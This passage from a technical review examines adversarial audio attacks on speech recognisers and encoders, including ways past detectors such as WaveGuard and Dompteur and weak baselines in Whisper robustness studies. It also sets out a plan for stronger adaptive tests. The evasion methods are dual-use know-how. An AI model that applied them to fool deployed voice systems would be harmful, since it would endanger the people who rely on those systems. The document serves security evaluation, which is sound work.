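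Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, left the check out of their loss and attacked the property that it relies on. At each moment t, DeepSpeech's recurrent layer combines the current input Xₜ, multiplied by weights W, with a hidden state hₜ that carries information from other moments, multiplied by weights U. They added a term to Carlini and Wagner's loss:

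$$\sum_t \left(\lVert U h_t \rVert^2 - \lVert W X_t \rVert^2\right)$$

Minimising this term makes the transcript depend more on the current sound and less on its context, so removing the end of the clip disturbs the beginning less. In one example, where the target was "hello google please cancel my medical appointment", the recogniser transcribed the first half of the clip as "helo google please cancel m", compared with "strage inlee" for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

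With the defender cutting clips in half, the AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.662 for word errors and from 0.916 to 0.622 for character errors. The perturbation was louder, at −30 dB instead of −45 dB (5.6 times the amplitude). The full transcripts were also a little further from the target, with 9% of characters wrong instead of 4%.

Liu and Ditzler therefore weakened the check but did not defeat it. Yang and colleagues' own combination attack had already reached lower AUCs when the check used a fixed half, though possibly on different recordings. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues is the stronger refutation, because it fooled the harder, random version of the check every time and added 1 dB of noise, compared with 15 dB for Liu and Ditzler.

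### How WaveGuard works

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compares the transcript of a recording with the transcript of a transformed copy. The transformation has to disturb an adversarial perturbation enough to change the transcript, though not necessarily to the right words, while leaving the transcript of ordinary speech mostly unchanged. The detector measures the difference by character error rate (the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer transcript) and rejects the recording if the rate exceeds a threshold.

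Three of the transformations are simple: rounding to 6 bits, filtering, and resampling to 6,000 samples per second and back. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description based on hearing or speech. Mel inversion reduces the recording to the energy in 80 mel bands, then estimates a waveform with those energies. The energies don't include phase, which describes how the waves line up in time, so the method has to estimate phase too.

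The last transformation is linear predictive coding (LPC), which models each sample as a weighted sum of the p samples before it:

$$x_n = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k x_{n-k} + e_n$$

The weights aₖ approximate the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and the remainder eₙ represents the source of the sound. WaveGuard keeps 20 weights for each 25-millisecond window and replaces the remainder with random noise.

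Hussain and colleagues expected these two reconstructions to resist a white-box attacker because a perturbation only works if it changes the information they keep. To get through LPC, for example, the attacker has to change the vocal-tract weights, and so the phonetic content of the speech, which should be hard to do with a quiet perturbation.

The argument is weaker for mel inversion, because DeepSpeech computes mel-based features itself and ordinary perturbations still work after that step. Hussain and colleagues answer that estimating the phase and the energies distorts the waveform enough to change the features. That distortion may protect the recogniser, or it may only make the gradient harder to follow.

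### WaveGuard's adaptive test

The adaptive attack asks for the target phrase t from both the recording and its transformed copy g(x+δ), within a limit ε on each sample:

$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \ell(g(x+\delta),\, t)$$

It runs for 5,000 steps and tightens the limit by 20% whenever it succeeds. Hussain and colleagues first approximated the gradient of g using BPDA with the identity function. Against this attack, the detector with LPC caught every clip, even when they let the attack change samples by up to 16,000, about half of the 16-bit range. The perturbation was then louder than the speech.

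If the evaluation had stopped there, robustness would have appeared near-perfect. Hussain and colleagues took the failure as a sign of bad gradients and wrote differentiable versions of LPC, mel inversion and downsampling for the backward pass. They also gave the attacker the exact random noise that LPC would use. The results below are for 100 clips, with changes to the audio measured on the 16-bit scale.

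| Transformation | Limit at the start | Average largest change | Peak loudness relative to speech | AUC | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 | 50% |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 | 50% |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 | 50% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 | 95.5% |
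| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 | 84% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 | 50% |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 | 50% |

The three simple transformations failed at low distortion. The AUC for rounding was far below 0.5, which means that the adversarial clips had become more consistent than ordinary speech. The two reconstructions failed completely only when the perturbation's peak reached 15% to 18% of the speech's peak, making the perturbation easy to hear. These perturbations were 27 to 30 times as large as the ones that fooled the undefended recogniser.

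The rounding result also shows how much the choice of attack matters. Yang and colleagues tested rounding to multiples of 256, and their adaptive attack changed samples only by whole multiples of 256. On the same dataset and recogniser, its perturbations averaged −9.5 dB. The attack on WaveGuard used BPDA, so it could push samples over a rounding boundary with smaller changes. It needed only −36.7 dB, although 6-bit rounding is four times coarser.

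Hussain and colleagues count a defence as broken when its AUC reaches 0.5 or less, which is generous to the defender. They measure detection accuracy on 100 adversarial and 100 ordinary clips at a fixed threshold. For mel inversion and LPC, the same threshold made no errors in the non-adaptive test with Carlini and Wagner's attack, so it must have accepted all the ordinary clips, and every error in the adaptive test must be a missed attack. At a limit of 500, LPC missed 28 of the 100 adversarial clips and mel inversion missed 9. At 1,000, LPC missed 55 and mel inversion missed 32. Not all of these attacks fully succeeded, because some transcripts only came close to the target phrase. Hussain and colleagues don't report how many clips both matched it exactly and escaped detection.

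The distortion figures are also probably too high. The attack tightens its limit only when both transcripts match the target exactly, but the detector tolerates a character error rate of 33% with mel inversion and 38% with LPC. An attacker could stop refining the second transcript once it was within that tolerance and use the remaining steps to make the perturbation quieter. The averages also include clips on which the attack never fully succeeded, and no test started from a limit between 1,000 and 4,000.

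### Later tests of WaveGuard

No adaptive attack on WaveGuard by other researchers appears to have been published, so the distortion figures for mel inversion and LPC come only from its developers. (Later researchers have run transferred attacks against it.)

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2021) tested WaveGuard against their own untargeted black-box attacks, which were not designed to evade it. The attacks find the parts of a recording that louder sounds mask, and either delete them or raise them to just below the level people can hear. WaveGuard's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56, little better than guessing. Its AUC for Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.67, while Hussain and colleagues had reported 0.99 to 1.00.

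The choice of target phrase probably explains much of that gap. Hussain and colleagues used phrases unrelated to the recording, such as "browse to evil dot com". Wu and Rajan used the faulty transcripts produced by their own attacks, which shared more than half of their words with the original. When a transformation removes the perturbation from such a clip, the transcript changes only a little, and the difference can stay below the threshold. WaveGuard may therefore miss an attack that changes one important word, even if the attack was not designed to evade it.

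A later detector, *DistriBlock* (2023), uses the probabilities that the recogniser assigns to possible outputs. Adaptive attacks got past it easily but produced much noisier audio, so the paper suggests filtering the audio to expose the noise, and reports average accuracy of up to 95.1% on the adaptive examples. An attacker could then include the filters in the loss. Hussain and colleagues did this with WaveGuard's filter, and the attack succeeded with almost the same distortion as it needed without a defence.

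### Dompteur's claim

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, start from the view that adversarial examples will always exist, and try to make them audible. They modified Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. Dompteur divides the recording into cells by time and frequency, and estimates for each cell the quietest sound that a person could hear, given the other sounds around it. It then applies a mask:

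$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

S is the sound level in the cell at time n and frequency k, H is the hearing threshold, and Φ is a margin in decibels. Cells with a mask of 0 become silent. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, and the researchers retrain the recogniser from scratch on the filtered speech.

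Retraining matters because an ordinary recogniser uses sound that people can't hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues removed that sound from the test recordings, unmodified Kaldi's WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. The retrained model, Dompteur with Φ = 0, had a WER of 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech.

A claim of robust accuracy fixes the budget and counts how often the attacker wins. Dompteur's claim allows the attacker to win and concerns what the winning recording sounds like. If A measures how noticeable the change is to a listener, the quantity to estimate is

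$$\min_{\delta} \; A(x,\, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

where f(x+δ) is the transcript. As with robust accuracy, testing gives only an upper limit on this quantity. Failed attacks say little, because an attack with no limit on the perturbation should eventually succeed. One successful clip that sounds clean would refute the claim for that clip, while a thousand noisy successes would be consistent with it. The claim is also useful only when somebody is listening and would react to the noise.

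### Dompteur's noise measurements

The adaptive attack had full access to the model and no limit on the perturbation. Its target transcription was the same four-word phrase for all 50 clips, each about five seconds long. It ran for up to 2,000 steps at each of four learning rates, which control the step size. The table uses the quietest successful perturbation for each clip.

Noise is measured in segmental SNR, the average of the SNRs of successive 16-millisecond segments. A segment from a pause counts as much as a segment of speech, so these figures are not comparable with the whole-clip SNRs of around 30 dB in the speaker-recognition tests.

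| System | Clean WER | Successes out of 50 | Average SNR | SNR of the cleanest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi | 5.90% | 50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Kaldi, attack hidden below the hearing threshold | 5.90% | 37 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
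| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 | – | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This is the difference between 8.71 dB and −15.62 dB, the second of which is an average of two clips. At Φ = 0, where Dompteur removes only what people can't hear, every attack succeeded with about 2.4 dB more noise than the ordinary attack on Kaldi. The large differences appear only at higher values of Φ, where Dompteur also removes sound that people can hear.

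The learning rate strongly affects these figures. The next table shows the average SNR at each rate, with the number of successes in brackets.

| Learning rate | Kaldi | Dompteur, Φ = 6 | Dompteur, Φ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.80 dB (50) | 1.21 dB (10) | – (0) |
| 0.1 | 2.15 dB (50) | −0.68 dB (22) | – (0) |
| 0.5 | −8.54 dB (49) | −7.74 dB (42) | −13.56 dB (1) |
| 1 | −13.68 dB (50) | −10.99 dB (43) | −17.69 dB (1) |

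On unmodified Kaldi, changing the learning rate alone made the noise 19.5 dB louder. At the two highest rates, successful attacks on Dompteur with Φ = 6 were slightly quieter than those on Kaldi. With Φ = 12, attacks succeeded only at those two rates, where the difference from Kaldi was 4 to 5 dB, based on one clip each. Most of the reported difference between the two systems therefore comes from comparing an attack with a low learning rate on Kaldi to one with a high learning rate on Dompteur.

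That comparison would be fair if only loud noise could fool Dompteur, but the attack was too weak to establish this. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe no step that reduces the noise after a success, whereas the attacks on temporal dependency and WaveGuard include one. They also multiply the gradient by the mask, so a silenced cell passes no gradient, and the attacker can't learn that making the cell slightly louder would bring it back. Higher margins silence more cells and block more of the gradient. BPDA with a smooth version of the mask could supply the missing gradient. The failure of all 50 unlimited attacks at Φ = 14 points to a weak search, and Eisenhofer and colleagues themselves suggest that new attack strategies might succeed.

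The attack that hides noise below the hearing threshold never succeeded against Dompteur in testing. This supports the basic idea, but the mask doesn't remove every inaudible change. It tests the total level in a cell, so a cell with loud speech passes through along with any perturbation in it. Suppose the speech in a cell is at 60 dB, the hearing threshold is 40 dB, and the perturbation is at 35 dB. Nobody would hear the perturbation, but it can change the level in that cell by almost half a decibel. An attack designed to use many such small changes would test the claim more directly.

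The attacker can also choose the recording. At Φ = 6, the successful attack with the highest SNR had about the same SNR as an average attack on Kaldi. With music instead of speech and Φ = 0, all 50 attacks succeeded, and their average SNR was 26.35 dB, about 3 dB higher than against Kaldi.

### The listening test

SNR is only a rough guide to what people notice, so Eisenhofer and colleagues ran a listening test with 355 people recruited online. Each participant rated six sets of recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). Each set contained the original recording, a hidden attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur with Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier version called the anchor. They chose clips on which the attack at Φ = 12 was cleanest, which favoured the attacker.

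Differences between the six versions explained 76.5% of the variation in ratings, a highly significant effect, and Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur forces perturbations into the audible range. But that statistic includes the original and the anchor, which differ by design, and they excluded anyone who couldn't tell those two apart, so it would be large even if attacks on Dompteur sounded no worse than attacks on Kaldi. The relevant test compares attacks on Dompteur directly with attacks on Kaldi at each margin. The speech sets also seem to be based on the only two clips that succeeded at Φ = 12.

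The participants could compare each recording with the clean original and knew that they were judging sound quality. Someone in a kitchen with a voice assistant has neither advantage, and may mistake the noise for a bad connection or a radio. A more realistic test would play single recordings without the original and ask whether anything seemed wrong. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a more ambitious goal for future work, a defence that forces the attacker to change the recording so much that people hear the command.

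As with WaveGuard, the only adaptive test of Dompteur appears to be the one its developers ran. They have released their code and trained models, so another team could start from the successful but loud attacks at Φ = 12 and reduce the noise for as long as the recogniser still outputs the target transcript.

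## Adversarially trained Whisper models tested with transferred attacks

Many developers build speech recognisers by fine-tuning Whisper, which copes well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings but poorly with noise that an attacker has optimised. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran 200 steps of PGD directly on undefended Whisper models, using 75 recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. At an SNR of 35 dB, the attack raised the WER of the multilingual small model from 2.0% to 75.4%, whereas white noise as loud as the speech raised it only to 52.0%. The large model's WER rose less under attack, from 1.6% to 45.3%.

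They also tried randomised smoothing on Whisper-base. WER under the same attack fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, while clean WER rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. They don't describe averaging the gradient over noise draws, so a stronger attack would probably raise WER above 35.6%.

Some published results for adversarially trained versions of Whisper look far better than this. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, report a WER of 8.69% under PGD for an adversarially trained Whisper-small, but they optimised the attack on the undefended model.

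### Attacks computed on undefended Whisper-small

Liao and colleagues wanted to show that existing defences miss a new kind of attack, so the older attacks in their paper are baselines. They computed every attack on the original Whisper-small, then tested defended systems on the altered recordings. The table gives the WER on 999 LibriSpeech recordings. The adversarially trained model in the table was trained with cross-entropy, Whisper's normal training loss.

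| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | AudioPure | WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.17% | 6.76% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.38% | 15.47% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 16.20% | 27.33% | 32.25% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 30.29% | 42.38% | 55.36% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 6.11% | 6.80% | 7.62% |
| Feature-space attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 70.86% | 57.03% |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and VMI-FGSM also corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points. Both changes help an attack transfer to other models. Muting Whisper puts the same 0.64-second sound before every recording to make the model output nothing.

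Under PGD, the adversarially trained model's WER is only three points above its clean WER, but the other results make it hard to conclude that the model is almost completely robust. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM do nearly the same damage to the undefended model, but the defended model's WER is almost twice as high under VMI-FGSM as under MI-FGSM. Muting Whisper is the most damaging attack on the undefended model and almost harmless after adversarial training. How well an attack transfers matters much more here than how strong it was on the original model. None of these results measures the WER that an attacker could cause by optimising on the defended model.

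Three other versions of adversarial training gave similar results, with WERs of 8% to 10% under PGD and 67% to 71% under the feature-space attack.

The AudioPure and WaveGuard columns have the same limitation, because the attacker didn't compute gradients through AudioPure's diffusion model or WaveGuard's transformation. WaveGuard is also a detector, so its WER presumably comes from transcripts of the transformed audio, and doesn't measure how many of these recordings it would have rejected.

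The Chinese results, which use character error rate, are also odd. With AudioPure in place, the error rate was 27.67% on clean speech but 5.96% on speech attacked with Muting Whisper. An attack should not lower the error rate this much, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

### A weak baseline

Liao and colleagues' PGD attack seems to have been weak even on undefended Whisper-small, the model it was optimised for. They tried budgets (ε) from 0.001 to 0.02 and kept 0.02, which gave a WER of 61.06%. *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a WER of 75.23% with PGD at ε = 0.002, on 500 LibriSpeech recordings. Olivier and Raj had already reached 77.4% at ε = 0.0015.

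A budget of 0.02 allows every perturbation that a budget of 0.002 does, so the best attack at 0.02 is at least as strong as the best attack at 0.002. Differences in scoring are unlikely to explain the gap, because Gao and colleagues cut each transcript to the length of the true one and capped WER at 100%, which would tend to lower their figure.

The search may have been too short. It used 50 steps of 0.0008, just enough to cross the budget once, while Olivier and Raj used 200 steps.

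*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar warning sign. It introduces an attack on live speech that uses only the beginning of a sentence and a language model's prediction of the rest. With no delay, this attack did more damage than PGD, even though PGD had the whole recording and the correct transcript. Xie and colleagues credit the language model's predictions. But both attacks had the same SNR limit, so a thorough PGD search could in principle have found any perturbation that the live attack produced. A weak PGD baseline is therefore at least part of the explanation.

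### When attacks transfer between recognisers

Transferred attacks often fail even on undefended speech recognisers. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) computed PGD attacks at 25 dB on one recogniser and tested them on others.

| Attacked model | Target model | Target's clean WER | WER under the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder | LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 14.13% |
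| LSTM encoder | Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 34.28% |
| LSTM encoder | LSTM encoder-decoder with the same encoder | 5.02% | 121% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 6.27% | 80.01% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer. Wav2vec 2.0 is pretrained on unlabelled speech, and both versions in the table started from the same pretrained weights. Attacks transferred well only between models that shared an encoder or an origin.

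The undefended LSTM model in the first row would look fairly robust if this were its only test. Adversarial training can have the same effect by changing a model's weaknesses. Perturbations made for the original model then stop working, even if the defended model has new weaknesses.

Relying on a single direct attack can also mislead an evaluator. Olivier and Raj found that Transformers were harder than LSTMs to attack with PGD but easier with Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. The targeted attack produced the chosen sentence every time on two Transformer models, with SNRs of 37 and 40 dB. On two LSTM models it succeeded 66% and 91% of the time and needed much louder perturbations, with SNRs of 14 and 23 dB. Olivier and Raj couldn't explain the reversal. They also found that models with both an encoder and a decoder were harder to attack than encoders alone, and suggested that the extra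 depth might be masking gradients.

### Changing speech representations instead of samples

The feature-space attack of Liao and colleagues doesn't add noise to the waveform. An encoder called WavLM first turns the recording into a sequence of vectors that represent its sounds. The attacker changes those vectors, and a vocoder, which is a network that generates audio from such vectors, produces a new recording:

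$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le 0.1\,\lVert E(x)\rVert$$

Here E is the encoder, V is the vocoder and δ is the change to the vectors. The attacker has the weights of both networks and of undefended Whisper-small, but never uses the defended model. The 10% limit applies to the vectors, so nothing directly limits how much any audio sample may change.

The attack probably changes the samples a lot, even where the recording sounds the same, because a vocoder doesn't reproduce the exact timing of every wave in the original. If it shifts a 1,000 Hz tone by a sixth of a millisecond, the difference between the old and new waveforms is as loud as the tone itself (an SNR of 0 dB), yet nobody would notice the shift in a single recording. Liao and colleagues report neither an SNR nor a largest sample change for this attack, and they argue that comparing norms across such different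 attacks isn't meaningful.

With the attack loss removed and the rest of the procedure unchanged, resynthesis raised the undefended model's WER from 4.75% on the original recordings to 6.6%. The attack optimisation therefore accounts for nearly all the damage to that model. Running the same control on each defended model would show whether adversarial training had made it worse at transcribing vocoder speech.

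Human listeners could still understand the altered recordings, with a transcription WER of 5.47%. Liao and colleagues also used three networks that predict how people would rate speech quality, on scales where higher is better.

| Recording | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.07 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| PGD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| VMI-FGSM | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| Feature-space attack | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 |

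The feature-space attack scored better than PGD on every scale. VMI-FGSM, the strongest waveform attack, only just passed the researchers' required minimum of 2.5. In a listening test, ten volunteers heard no difference in 86% of pairs of original and altered recordings, and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of altered recordings played alone. The paper mentions no pairs of identical recordings, which would have shown how often the volunteers reported a difference that wasn't there.

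The attack also worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a smartphone microphone. In a test with 100 sentences, WER was 78.23% for altered speech and 7.45% for ordinary speech recorded the same way.

Liao and colleagues conclude that testing against additive noise can overestimate a recogniser's security. Their evidence supports this, but it bears on two separate claims about the adversarially trained models.

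Whether the model withstands white-box attacks within its training budget remains untested. The 8.69% doesn't show that it does, because PGD never used the defended model's gradients. The resynthesised recordings behind the 71.26% almost certainly lie far outside any small limit on how much each sample can change, so that result doesn't refute the claim. Liao and colleagues don't state the budget used in adversarial training, so even PGD at 0.02 may have exceeded it.

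Adversarial training on small waveform changes gave almost no protection against this attack, lowering WER by about four points. The model still gets most of the words wrong, although a listener hears nearly the same sentence, so it does not resist adversarial audio in general.

AudioPure didn't help against that attack either, but it did better against another that goes beyond ordinary noise. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes a transferable attack on the meaning carried by speech tokens. Under this attack, Whisper's WER was 96.8% with a speech-enhancement network and 21.6% with AudioPure. This attack also wasn't adapted to the defence.

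### Direct attacks on adversarially trained Whisper

A white-box test of other adversarially trained Whisper models appeared in October 2026. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) considers an organisation that fine-tunes a public speech recogniser and keeps the new weights private. An attacker can still compute perturbations on the public version and play them to the private one.

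The TransferBreaker study fine-tuned Whisper-medium on about 30 hours of speech per language and compared standard adversarial training with two alternatives. Base adversarial training generates its examples against the frozen public model, since the attacker has that model. TransferBreaker, the full method, alternates between attacks on the public model and attacks that combine the gradients of both models. It also penalises the encoder when its output for attacked speech moves away from the public model's output for clean speech.

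The attack took 50 steps with momentum and halved its step size whenever progress stalled. It kept the SNR at 27 dB or higher, while training used 22 dB. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06, that allows changes of 0.0027 per sample in testing and 0.0048 in training, so these attacks are within the budget used in training.

| Training | Language | Clean WER | Attack transferred from public Whisper | White-box attack |
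|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Polish | 9.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Standard adversarial | Polish | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| Base adversarial | Polish | 11.0% | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | Polish | 12.0% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Portuguese | 12.5% | 83.6% | – |
| Standard adversarial | Portuguese | 16.1% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Base adversarial | Portuguese | 14.2% | 19.6% | 64.7% |
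| TransferBreaker | Portuguese | 15.1% | 21.7% | 58.3% |

The transferred attack's results rank the three defences in the wrong order for white-box robustness. Base adversarial training looks best against the transferred attack, with about half the WER of standard adversarial training, but is the worst of the three under direct attack. The model trained this way learned to resist the perturbations that work on the public model, which are only some of those that work on the private model.

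Nafez and colleagues also tested attackers with partial knowledge. The figures below are for the Polish TransferBreaker model.

| What the attacker uses to compute the attack | WER |
|---|---|
| The public Whisper model | 24.2% |
| A copy trained with the same method on other data | 44.1% |
| A copy trained with the same method on the same data | 48.6% |
| The defended model itself | 57.5% |

An attacker can remove most of the apparent robustness without the model's weights. Knowing the training method and having other Polish speech is enough to raise the WER by 20 points. Even attacks transferred from a copy trained on the same data with a different random seed raise the WER by nine points less than attacking the model directly.

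The paper's main result is that average WER under attacks computed on the public model falls from 92.6% to 27.8% across three languages and four models. The evidence for this is good. TransferBreaker also comes within 0.6 points of standard adversarial training in all four white-box comparisons, and Nafez and colleagues conclude from this that it generalises to broad white-box robustness. But the recogniser still gets more than half its words wrong in those comparisons, so it isn't robust in any useful sense.

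Adversarial training probably helped. A direct attack on the ordinarily fine-tuned Polish model should produce a WER at least as high as the transferred attack's 86.7%, so the adversarially trained model's 57.0% looks like an improvement of around 30 points. But the 57.0% comes from one attack with 50 steps, and a better search could only raise it. In the transferred tests, PGD with 1,000 steps raised the Portuguese TransferBreaker model's WER from 21.7% to 25.3%, although on Polish it was slightly weaker than the 50-step attack. The white-box test should include the same variety of attacks.

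### Testing the defended Whisper-small models directly

These results don't tell us what a direct attack would do to the models that Liao and colleagues tested, which differ in size, language and training. No white-box test of those models appears to have been published. A suitable one would have four parts:

1. State the training budget, then run PGD on each defended model at that budget and at several smaller and larger ones.
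2. Start with 50 steps, increase to 1,000, and add restarts and momentum until WER stops rising.
3. Replay the best attacks from undefended Whisper-small and keep whichever recording does the most damage to each transcript.
4. Optimise the feature-space attack on the defended model too, and report it separately, with the resynthesis control for the same model.

The evaluator should score the finished adversarial recordings with Whisper's normal decoding. Attacks usually compute the loss by giving the decoder the correct earlier words, but in real use the decoder receives its own output. One early mistake can make it repeat itself or produce an unrelated sentence. In an example from Nafez and colleagues, a Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit. An attack can therefore raise the loss without changing many words, or cause far more errors than the loss suggests.

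Computing time is a small obstacle. Running the feature-space attack for 50 steps took about ten seconds per recording, or 2.8 hours for all 999 on one graphics card. Repeating this on the four adversarially trained models would take about 11 hours. At the same speed per step, 1,000 steps would take about 56 hours for each model, and PGD should take less time because it doesn't run the encoder or the vocoder.

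If direct PGD raised WER to near 57%, the 8.69% would mostly reflect poor transfer. If WER stayed near 9% through all the stronger searches, these models would be far more robust within their budget than the ones Nafez and colleagues trained, and the next step would be to look for gradient masking.

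## Encoders attacked through their embeddings

Many audio systems share the same few encoders, so hardening one encoder could protect every system that uses it. Developers usually try to do this by training the encoder to keep its output, called an embedding, steady when the sound changes slightly. The embedding is a vector or a sequence of vectors, which the rest of the system (the head) turns into a label, a transcript or an answer. An evaluator can attack a hardened encoder by moving the embedding as far as possible or by making the whole system give a wrong output. A model that withstands one of these attacks can still do badly against the other.

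### Two objectives

With an encoder E and a head h, the embedding attack solves

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; D\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big)$$

where D is a measure of distance, such as squared Euclidean distance or one minus the cosine similarity. The output attack solves

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(h(E(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The embedding attack needs neither the correct answer y nor the head. This is convenient when the head is a language model with billions of parameters, or when the evaluator doesn't know which head a developer will use.

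When PGD maximizes the distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings, it has to start from a random perturbation. At δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero too.

In an invented example, an encoder's embeddings have two numbers, and the head answers "yes" if the second is positive and "no" otherwise. A clip has the embedding (1.0, 0.4), so the answer is "yes". An attacker can stay within the budget and move the embedding anywhere inside an ellipse that extends 2.0 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. Hardening shrinks the first distance to 0.6 but leaves the second at 0.5.

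| Encoder | Attack | Embedding after the attack | Shift | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Embedding | (3.0, 0.4) | 2.0 | Yes |
| Original | Output | (1.0, −0.1) | 0.5 | No |
| Hardened | Embedding | (1.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | Yes |
| Hardened | Output | (1.0, −0.1) | 0.5 | No |

Hardening reduced the largest possible shift in the embedding by 70%. The embedding attack never changes the answer, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would count the clip as robust. The output attack changes the answer with a smaller shift, both before and after hardening, because it moves the embedding in the one direction that the head uses.

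A small enough shift would guarantee the answer. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, give the condition for a linear head, which scores class j as wⱼ·z + bⱼ for an embedding z. The distance from z to the nearest decision boundary is

$$m = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{(w_y - w_j)\cdot z + b_y - b_j}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert_2}$$

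and the prediction cannot change while the shift is smaller than m. In the example m is 0.4, so a largest shift of 0.6 guarantees nothing. Using the condition as a proof is difficult even when the numbers look favourable, because an attack finds only a lower bound on the largest shift.

### Bird-sound classifiers tested with both attacks

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained and tested bird-identification models with both kinds of attack. The models were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and AudioProtoPNet, which adds a layer that compares parts of a recording's embedding with 20 learned prototypes for each species. They trained the models on recordings of individual birds from a public collection and tested them on seven sets of field recordings from other places, with background noise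 and overlapping calls.

The attacks changed the log-mel spectrogram, not the waveform. Heinrich and colleagues rescaled the spectrograms to have a standard deviation of about 1, so a budget of 0.1 lets each cell change by up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is about 1.3 dB if the original values were in decibels, as their range suggests. These budgets can't be compared directly with limits on changes to audio samples, and some of the altered spectrograms may not correspond to any real waveform.

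Each model had three versions, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at ε = 0.1. Adversarial training used a single gradient step to find each perturbation, targeting the embedding in one version and the output in the other. Testing used ten-step white-box PGD at five budgets from 0.001 to 0.2.

Clean performance is the class mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species. The robustness score is

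$$\exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{clean precision}}{\text{precision under attack}}\right)$$

capped at 1. It falls much faster than precision does. A score of 0.56 means that the model kept about 63% of its clean precision, and a score of 0.01 means that it kept about 18%.

| Model | Training attack | Clean precision | Embedding attack, ε = 0.01 | Output attack, ε = 0.01 | Embedding attack, ε = 0.05 | Output attack, ε = 0.05 |
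|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Below 0.01 |
| ConvNeXt | Embedding | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.12 | Below 0.01 |
| ConvNeXt | Output | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.27 | Below 0.01 |
| AudioProtoPNet | None | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Below 0.01 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Embedding | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Below 0.01 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Output | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.56 | Below 0.01 |

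At ε = 0.05, half the budget used in training, AudioProtoPNet trained on output attacks kept about 63% of its clean precision under the embedding attack but less than 18% under the output attack. An evaluation with only the embedding attack would have made the model look moderately robust.

Training on output attacks also protected against embedding attacks, and did so better than training on embedding attacks. Embedding training helped only slightly against output attacks. At ε = 0.01, it raised AudioProtoPNet's score against them from 0.03 to 0.09, or from about 22% to 29% of clean precision.

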